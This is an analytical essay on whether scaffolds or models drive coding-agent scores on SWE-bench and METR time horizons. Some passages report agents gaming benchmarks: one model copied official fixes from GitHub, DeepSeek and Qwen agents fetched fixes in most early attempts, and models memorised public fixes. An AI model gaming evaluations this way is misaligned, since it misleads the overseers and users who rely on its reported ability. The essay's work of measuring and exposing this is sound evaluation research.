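| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |

Opus 4.5's scores vary by only 1.2 points. The spread is also small in logits, at 0.07, so the ceiling doesn't explain it. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)*, a separate set of results from April, lists the same model at between 74.6% and 77.1% in three scaffolds, a spread of 0.14 logits. Sonnet 4.5 varies more, gaining 7.6 points, or 0.38 logits, when SWE-agent replaces mini-SWE-agent.

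In a two-way analysis of variance, the model accounts for 66% of the variation in this table's scores and the scaffold for 16%. The remainder mixes chance with how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. If we leave out Opus 4.5, one of the five models, the model's share falls to 10% and the scaffold's rises to 49%. Chance also matters, since a score near 76% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

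Other comparisons on Verified show bigger differences between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites independent monitoring that found gaps of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Elaborate scaffolds don't always score higher. Vals AI measured GPT 5.5 at 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. But the Codex runs cost less than half as much and finished in under two minutes instead of seven, so Codex may have scored lower simply because it stopped earlier.

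The best-known figure against convergence comes from *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark built from 41 code repositories. Its human fixes average 107 lines across four files, whereas about a third of the problems in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues tried Agentless, the fixed pipeline that had helped GPT-4o so much, but set it aside because it struggled to edit several files. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the paper, solved 43.6% of the public problems using SWE-agent.

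Opus 4.5 later solved 45.9% of tasks in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Zhang and colleagues point out that this 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard scaffold. They conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are comparable and the tasks are long.

Percentage points slightly exaggerate the contrast with Verified, because the same difference in logits is more points near 50%. But the gap is still 0.38 logits, several times the spread for Opus 4.5 in either of the Verified comparisons. Longer tasks could explain the difference, because they give a scaffold more chances to lose information or catch a mistake. The comparison with six models is weaker evidence, because all six were frontier models, like the 18 that Gundlach and colleagues studied, while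 scores on Vals AI's full list of models in mini-SWE-agent range from 7.8% to 97.0%.

### Faulty problems, copied fixes and selected scores

Some of the rise in SWE-bench scores came from changing the problems. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original problems and removed 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. For example, one issue reported that the scikit-learn library ignored a setting, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning with an exact wording that the issue didn't mention. The 500 problems in Verified all passed this screening. GPT-4o with Agentless scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, a gain of 0.96 logits with no change in model or scaffold. Part of this gain came from removing impossible problems and part from a shift towards easier ones.

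Verified still had faults. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of Verified's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. If a model could pass those tests only by having memorized the original fixes, the highest score without memorization would be about 84%. Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have passed some without memorization, because a test that rejects some correct solutions can accept others, and a model may match what the developers wanted by following the project's conventions. It may also have memorized some of the original fixes, which are public. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of them.

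Memorised fixes are stored in the model, so the decomposition above counts them as model gains. This probably inflates the model's share of the growth, especially in the last few points before saturation. Jimenez and colleagues found early on that most models did about equally well on issues from before and after the start of 2023, which suggested that memorisation wasn't raising scores much. But that result is weak evidence about models trained years later on far more code.

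SWE-bench Pro was meant to solve this. Deng and colleagues took the public problems from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on their code, and bought private code from start-ups for another 276 problems. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public problems and 9.1% of the private ones. Private code may be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. But GPT-5 fell less, from 41.8% to 15.7%, and difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain why Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 on the public problems but not on the private ones.

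By July 2026 frontier models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. That month OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken. In a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor estimated that 15 to 24% were unsolvable.

Agents had also found ways to look up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 problems it solved. Only 237 of those results held up once the researchers blocked GitHub. This kind of cheating depends partly on whether the scaffold gives the model web access, so a richer scaffold can raise an agent's score without making it any better at programming. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public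 problems and blocked web access. Opus 5 in Claude Code then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642, though it could still have memorised fixes during training. In a separate scaffold experiment, the scores of two of three models varied by less than two points.

Selection also affects the record because developers choose which scaffold to report, and some have chosen which problems to count. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that GPT-5's reported score covered 477 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489, because the rest didn't run reliably on the developers' systems. GPT-5's 74.9% would be 71.5% if all 23 missing problems counted as failures. Lucky runs and scaffolds tuned to the benchmark are also more likely to reach the top of a leaderboard. Using scores from one tester and one scaffold avoids much of this, but the scaffold can still change over time. According to SWE-bench, results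 from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable because version 2 changed how models issue commands.

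## METR's time horizons under simple and elaborate scaffolds

METR, which ran the 2023 study under its old name, ARC Evals, tests models from many developers on its own tasks and reports the results as time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Unlike a percentage score, a horizon has no ceiling. METR has also tracked horizons long enough to estimate how fast they grow, so we can convert a gain from a better scaffold into months of progress.

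### How METR estimates a horizon

The task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Human times. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. Agent runs. The agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores the result.
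3. Curve fitting. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where α is higher for more capable agents and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logit used above for SWE-bench scores. It equals zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

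A hypothetical agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes. Its predicted success rate is 80% on tasks of about 26 minutes, 77% on 32-minute tasks, and 23% on tasks of about eight and a half hours. If a better scaffold added 0.6 logits at every task length, α would rise to 4.8 and the horizon would double to 256 minutes. At this slope, a gain of 0.74 logits, the amount GPT-4o gained from Agentless, would multiply the horizon by about 2.4.

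A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are probably longer than an experienced employee would need, since the people METR hires have never seen the project before.

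### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table gives some of the estimates from this period. The first five come from METR's January release, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

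| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time depends on the tasks and the starting date. With the January suite, METR got 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days with the old suite. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the range of these estimates.

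The 27-hour figure also comes from different tasks. METR had warned in May that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks. The figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers, and models did worse on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

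METR made most of its measurements up to early 2026 with two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Before it changed its testing software, it mainly used Triframe and Modular, which is very similar to ReAct. METR first tries each new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix any spurious failures, then runs the main test on separate tasks. The scaffold can therefore change from one model to the next, so the time-horizon trend isn't a pure measure of the models.

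The scaffolds are unlikely to explain much of the growth, though. Opus 4.5's horizon was 89 times GPT-4's, or about six and a half doublings. Better scaffolds would have had to multiply the horizon by more than nine to account for half of those doublings. METR has compared scaffolds directly and found no improvement close to that size.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Companies put a lot of work into their coding products, so sceptics suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds were limiting the models' performance. In February 2026 a METR researcher tested this by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then comparing their time horizons with those METR had already measured in its own scaffolds.

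| Scaffold | Model | How the agent chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Opus 4.5 | The model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | The main agent runs a simple loop, but can start sub-agents to search code or plan. |
| Triframe | GPT-5 | Before every action, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions and several raters compare them. Only the highest-rated action goes ahead. |
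| Codex | GPT-5 | The model runs a simple loop much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file editor. |

Claude Code and Codex also have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each company has optimised its product for its own models. But the two comparisons test different things, because Claude Code is more elaborate than the METR scaffold used with Opus 4.5, while Codex has a simpler control flow than Triframe, which calls GPT-5 many times before each action.

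The researcher made small changes to both commercial products, adding messages about how many tokens the agent had left and retrying calls that timed out. Where a product did much worse than METR's scaffold on a task, the researcher read the transcripts to look for technical faults. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and the researcher rescored those runs. This search could only raise the products' scores. An automated scan, followed by manual review, checked for cheating.

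Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better or worse than the scaffold it was compared with. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap sample is a simulated repeat of the experiment. The analyst draws tasks and runs at random from the real data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizons, typically thousands of times. If one scaffold has the longer horizon in nearly every sample, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few lucky tasks. A conventional significance test would require this in about 97.5% of samples. The Opus 4.5 result is almost a tie, while the GPT-5 result somewhat favours Triframe.

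The transcripts suggest why the commercial products didn't do better. People normally use them interactively, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and found at the last step that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a few queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that didn't print the answers.

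A shortage of tokens was another possible explanation. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so the researcher repeated that test with 32 million tokens, four times as many. The preliminary horizon barely changed. The other limits that the researcher listed are harder to dismiss:

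- OpenAI also had a version of the model called GPT-5-Codex, which might have used Codex much better. The researcher doubted that it would have more than doubled the horizon.
- METR's adapted versions of both products were still rough. Minor changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might have produced moderately better results.
- METR's tasks probably differ somewhat from the work people give these products.

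METR's own scaffolds also had an advantage, because METR compared each commercial product with whichever of its two scaffolds had done better with that model in preliminary tests. This was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Earlier trials of Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had also shown no major improvement.

### How large a difference could METR have missed?

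"No significant difference" means that the data can't rule out a difference of zero, but they may not rule out a large difference either. In METR's January time horizon estimates, the top of the interval is more than four times the bottom for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

We can roughly work out what this means for the scaffold comparison. Suppose the errors are approximately normal on a log scale and about as large as in January. If the errors in the two scaffolds' results were independent, a scaffold that really doubled Opus 4.5's horizon would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. In fact both scaffolds faced the same tasks, so some of the error cancels out. If three quarters of the variance in the difference cancels, the chance of detecting a doubling rises to about three quarters. The bootstrap percentages then imply the following ranges for the commercial scaffold's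 horizon as a multiple of METR's:

| Rough 95% range | Independent errors | Three quarters of the variance cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code relative to ReAct | 0.36 to 2.8 | 0.60 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5, Codex relative to Triframe | 0.21 to 1.6 | 0.46 to 1.3 |

The GPT-5 test makes it unlikely that Codex doubled the horizon. The Opus 4.5 test may not rule out a doubling, even though its result was nearly a tie.

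When METR changed its testing software, it used a paired comparison to detect differences that wide confidence intervals had hidden. In January it reported results for five models on the same tasks in Vivaria, its old system, and Inspect, its new one. The two systems used somewhat different scaffolds and prompts. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78. The intervals overlapped heavily for both models, but when METR compared scores task by task, both did significantly better in Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. The effect was small and may depend on the tasks, since on the newer suite o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

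More runs of the same tasks wouldn't narrow the intervals much. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If runs were independent given the task's length, the figure would be about 60%. METR needs more tasks, especially long ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

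The uncertainty grows as models approach the limit of the suite. Opus 4.6's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. Cotra explains that when a model nearly saturates the benchmark, few tasks remain that could distinguish one level of ability from another. Comparing two scaffolds with Opus 4.6 on that suite would therefore have revealed very little. Success rates on individual tasks can put tighter limits on the effect of a scaffold than time horizons can. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found gaps of only 0 to 8 percentage points between three scaffolds running the same model.

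### Four days with o1-preview

METR's experience in September 2024 seems to contradict the February result. METR was testing o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In METR's existing scaffold, o1-preview scored well below GPT-4o, an older and cheaper model. After four days of work on the scaffold, o1-preview was level with the best public model. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview but now considers Triframe suited to reasoning models in general.

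OpenAI's new model had the same weights throughout those four days, so its first score reflected a poor match with the scaffold. That score alone would have suggested that the model was a step backwards.

The two results are compatible because METR started with different scaffolds. In 2024, it put a new kind of model into a scaffold built for older ones. By 2026, it had scaffolds that worked well with reasoning models, and it compared them with others that also worked well. A badly matched scaffold can greatly reduce a model's performance, while replacing one good scaffold with another may change little. The February test therefore doesn't show how a new kind of model would perform in today's scaffolds, or whether a much better scaffold could be built. METR's horizons estimate what a model can do with a reasonable amount of elicitation, and the true limit could be higher.

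### A scaffold gain in months

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a scaffold that doubles the horizon is worth 3.6 months of progress. More generally, a scaffold that multiplies the horizon by *g* is worth

3.6 × log₂ *g* months.

A 30% longer time horizon equals about 1.4 months of progress, and a fourfold gain equals 7.2 months. For Claude Code with Opus 4.5, the most favourable value in the table of ranges above (2.8) equals a little over five months, or less than three months with the smaller errors. For Codex with GPT-5, the corresponding limits are about two and a half months and one and a half months. The best estimates are roughly zero for Claude Code and negative for Codex.

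When the trend is faster, the gain from the same scaffold equals fewer months of model progress, because developers would not have to wait as long for a new model that provided the same gain. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, doubling the horizon would have equaled seven months of progress.

A single better scaffold would also raise the curve only once, so forecasts that extrapolate time horizons would shift by a few months and keep the same slope. Scaffolds would have to keep improving to affect the growth rate. Horizons currently double about 3.3 times a year, so if better scaffolds alone doubled them once a year, they would account for about 30% of the growth. The February comparison can't measure scaffolds' contribution to growth because it used scaffolds from a single date.

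### Is every doubling the same size?

The conversion into months treats every doubling as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dispute this. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be curved, and their model predicted results on held-out tasks better on all 12 of their measures.

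The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a task that takes a person 20 minutes is, on average, barely harder for an AI system than one that takes three. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o's horizon was 53% longer in Vivaria than in Inspect, but both values lie in this flat region, so the difference in ability was probably small. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have horizons of several hours, where the line is close to straight, so this problem hardly affects the February comparison.

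Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential trend itself. After rescaling, the abilities their model estimated almost matched METR's horizons on a log scale (*R*² = 0.996). But they note that the line could bend again for tasks longer than the current ones. A doubling from 13 to 27 hours might then be a bigger or smaller step than a doubling from two to four.

The human times are another source of error. For 29% of the tasks in the January suite, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for comparing scaffolds, because both are tested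 on the same tasks, and multiplying all the human times by the same number doesn't change the ratio between two horizons. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR's harder tasks attracted more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong, and so could the estimate of how many months of progress a scaffold is worth.

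## Coding experiments that swap the scaffold and keep the model

METR's February test did not rule out sizeable scaffold effects, because it had few long tasks and tested each commercial product with only one model. Coding benchmarks with hundreds of problems can detect smaller effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in the same three scaffolds on the same problems. They also repeated many of these combinations unchanged, so they could compare the effect of switching scaffolds with chance variation between runs.

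### How much a score changes by chance

Models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores from repeated runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A 3-point gain from a single run with a new scaffold may therefore be due to chance.

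Testing both scaffolds on the same problems removes some of the noise, since a very hard problem counts equally against both. The difference in their scores comes only from problems that one solves and the other doesn't. If scaffold A alone solves *b* of *n* problems and scaffold B alone solves *c*, A's lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. McNemar's exact test assumes the scaffolds are equally good, so that each of these *b* + *c* problems is like a coin toss, and uses the binomial distribution to calculate the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

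By the same reasoning, if two runs of an unchanged agent disagree on a share *f* of *n* problems, each disagreement is equally likely to raise or lower the difference between their scores by 1/*n*, so the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of √(*f*/*n*). In Liu and Han's data, reruns typically disagreed on 13% of the 45 hardest problems, or about six, which gives a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If two scaffolds disagreed on six problems and all six favoured the same scaffold, the *p*-value would still be 2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.03, and a five-to-one split would give 0.22. With 445 problems and a disagreement rate of 7%, the standard deviation is only 1.3 points.

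Extra runs reduce the noise slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain on Verified takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

### Seven models in three scaffolds

Liu and Han used Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding product, as scaffolds. They divided the usable problems in Verified into the 45 hardest, which human developers had expected to take more than an hour, and 447 others. They cut off internet access because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had fetched the official fix in 312 of 439 attempts.

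The table gives the percentage of the 45 hardest problems solved, averaged over one to three runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 23.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 44.3 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.9 | 48.9 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.2 | 45.6 | 60.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 52.2 | 55.6 | 50.0 |
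| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 84.4 |

Each scaffold comes first, or ties for first, with at least two models. Averaged over all seven models, the scaffolds differ by at most 1.5 points. In a two-way analysis of variance on this table, the model accounts for about 96% of the variation and the scaffold for 0.2%. Without Opus 5.5, the shares are about 86% and 1%. These results support the differences claim more firmly than the five-model comparison on Verified, where leaving out one model cut the share explained by model choice to 10%. But the models here cover a much wider range of ability, which raises their share.

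Four of the models also attempted the larger set, which has enough problems to limit how large a difference between scaffolds could be. Liu and Han called a difference bounded within 5 points if its whole 90% interval lay between −5 and +5, and eight of the twelve comparisons met this standard. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

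A bound in percentage points is less informative when success rates are near 100%. On the 391 problems where Opus 5.5 completed a run in all three scaffolds, it failed 19 in Claude Code and 27 in mini-SWE-agent. The gap is only 2 points, but 0.37 logits. The difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but Claude Code could still give the best models a useful advantage.

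On the hardest problems, changing the scaffold flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the agent unchanged, while changing the model flipped 26%. Scaffolds also didn't seem to be reliably better at particular problems. With the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of scaffolds solved a problem in each of two runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful scaffold changed in seven.

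In a smaller check by Liu and Han, Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of the 45 hardest problems in a year-old release of Claude Code and 35 or 36 in the current one. Removing either the shell or the file-editing tools made about as little difference. Liu and Han also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant gain in score, although token use nearly doubled. At least on problems like these, a year of work on an already good scaffold seems to have improved scores very little.

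Other groups found similar results. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Arena tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, a minimal scaffold with four tools. Changing the scaffold moved pass rates by only a few points. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on longer work, a chain of requests on the same code. None of three other scaffolds beat mini-SWE-agent with any of four models. In 139 of the 264 cases where a model failed a chain in both scaffolds being compared, it first failed at the same request.

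### Exceptions that reverse between models

With Qwen 3.8 27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the 445 scored problems was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than that of the other two scaffolds. Much of the gap probably comes from a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response. When the model hit this limit in Claude Code, the scaffold prompted it to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, of which 33 failed. The gap fell to between 3 and 5 points after excluding problems on which an attempt by either scaffold being compared had ended at a limit. Liu and Han then raised OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on the affected problems. The number of successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076).

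With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest problems in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This 14-point lead is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of problems, so it probably overstates the true effect. The lead was under 2 points on the larger set and about 3 points on the two sets combined.

The larger set also shows that a single run can mislead. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which would have been significant on its own. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

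Small models may depend more on which scaffold they are paired with. *Pairing Matters* (2026) compares lightweight models in six scaffolds. One of the models, Qwen3-Coder, solved 79 problems in at least one scaffold but only five in all six. Chance would produce some of this gap, since more attempts tend to raise the first number and lower the second, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance alone.

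### Splitting the variance in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 problems of SWE-Bench Pro V2, their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Pi and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent has only the shell and stops any command after 30 seconds. The last column is the gap between each model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds, calculated before rounding.

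| Percentage solved | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 performed almost the same across scaffolds. Inkling did significantly worse in Pi than in either of the other scaffolds. It solved 66 problems only in OpenCode and 18 only in Pi, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

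Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in individual outcomes goes with each factor:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Problem | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% |
| Particular pairing of model and scaffold | 0.36% |
| Everything else | 65.0% |

We can nearly reproduce the middle rows from the scores. Each of the 5,778 outcomes counts as 1 if the agent solved the problem and 0 if it didn't. The overall success rate is 93.9%, so the total variance is 0.939 × 0.061 ≈ 0.057. The models' averages are 97.1%, 96.2% and 88.5%, with a variance of about 0.0015, or 2.6% of the total. The scaffolds' averages are 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, with a variance of about 0.00016, or 0.28% of the total.

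The model's share is small partly because all three models are close to the ceiling, so their averages can't differ much. It is also small because a single pass or fail is very noisy. If one model solved each problem with probability 60% and another with probability 40%, the gap would be large, but the model would explain only 4% of the variance in outcomes, because each attempt would still be close to a coin toss. So the 2.65% share doesn't mean that the choice of model is unimportant.

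The "everything else" row mixes luck with any tendency of a model or scaffold to do well on particular problems, because each combination has only one counted attempt. Separating them would require reruns.

The model accounts for about nine times as much of the variance as the scaffold, and typical differences between models are about three times as large as those between scaffolds (3.8 points against 1.3). This ratio is more informative than either share alone. But someone who has already chosen a model also cares about how well it suits each scaffold. Adding the variance due to the pairing of model and scaffold to the scaffold's share reduces the variance ratio to about four to one.

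Most of the model's share comes from Inkling. The other two models' averages differ by only 0.9 points, less than the gap between Kimi K3's scores on different scaffolds. A developer choosing between those two models could reasonably give the scaffold as much attention as the model. The ratio supports the differences claim for these three models and three competent scaffolds. It doesn't show how a much weaker model, a scaffold without tools or a future scaffold would perform, so the threshold and growth claims remain open.

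The experiment also had less protection against cheating than the benchmark's main results. Dan and colleagues graded these attempts in the container where the agent had worked, so a forged software package could have helped an agent pass.

### Opposite results on private tasks

Public benchmarks may hide scaffold effects if models have memorised the fixes. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 179 tasks from private company code and 77 programming-contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs. It compared each vendor's own scaffold with deepagents, which works with models from any vendor. Each agent attempted 80 of the tasks twice.

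On average, the vendor's scaffold was 1.25 points worse with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.25 points better with GPT-5.5. The 95% intervals ran from −10.0 to 7.5 and from −4.4 to 6.9, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Splitting the tasks by type gave a different picture:

| Model and tasks | Vendor's scaffold (%) | deepagents (%) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 61 company tasks | 37.7 | 46.7 | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
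| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2 | 60.5 | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |
| GPT-5.5, 61 company tasks | 41.8 | 40.2 | +1.6 (−5.7 to +9.0) |
| GPT-5.5, 19 contest tasks | 100 | 100 | 0 |

For Opus 4.8, the average is near zero because two large effects cancel out. When Arjmandi shuffled the task labels at random, a contrast this large appeared only 0.3% of the time. But this way of splitting the tasks was chosen after the results were known, and other splits were available. There were only 19 contest tasks, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern.

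The choice of tasks is another limitation. Arjmandi deliberately included every task on which the two vendors' agents had disagreed in a preliminary run. These made up 30% of the 80 tasks but only 9% of the full collection, so the averages may not apply to ordinary work. Liu and Han's results bound the average effect over many problems, which doesn't rule out a large effect on one kind of problem.

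### What the scaffold does to cost

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of problems can differ greatly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hardest problems, Liu and Han found that each solved problem cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

Most of the cost comes from text that the scaffold sends to the model repeatedly. Every step includes a fixed preamble of instructions and tool descriptions, plus the history so far. If the preamble has *P* tokens, each step adds *g* tokens to the history, and the agent takes *n* steps, the total input is roughly

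*nP* + *gn*²/2.

The preamble is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the number of steps is squared in the formula, so a scaffold with a short preamble can still use more tokens if it takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took 104 steps and added about 1,300 tokens per step, while mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and added about 1,040 tokens per step. The formula gives totals of about 8.8 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.5 million for mini-SWE-agent. At the vendor's prices, mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more.

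The most striking cost figure comes from Vats and Golev's study of 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each agent got one attempt of up to 15 minutes per task.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

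The study's better evidence on token use comes from comparing OpenHands with OpenCode, because it added up prompt, output and cached tokens in the same way for both. Their counts differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 1.8 with MiniMax. OpenCode apparently used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while their success rates differed by 2 points with one model and 8 with the other, but Goose's token count looks too low. It works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which hardly leaves room for the instructions and the task, let alone the history. Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out text that the scaffold sent again.

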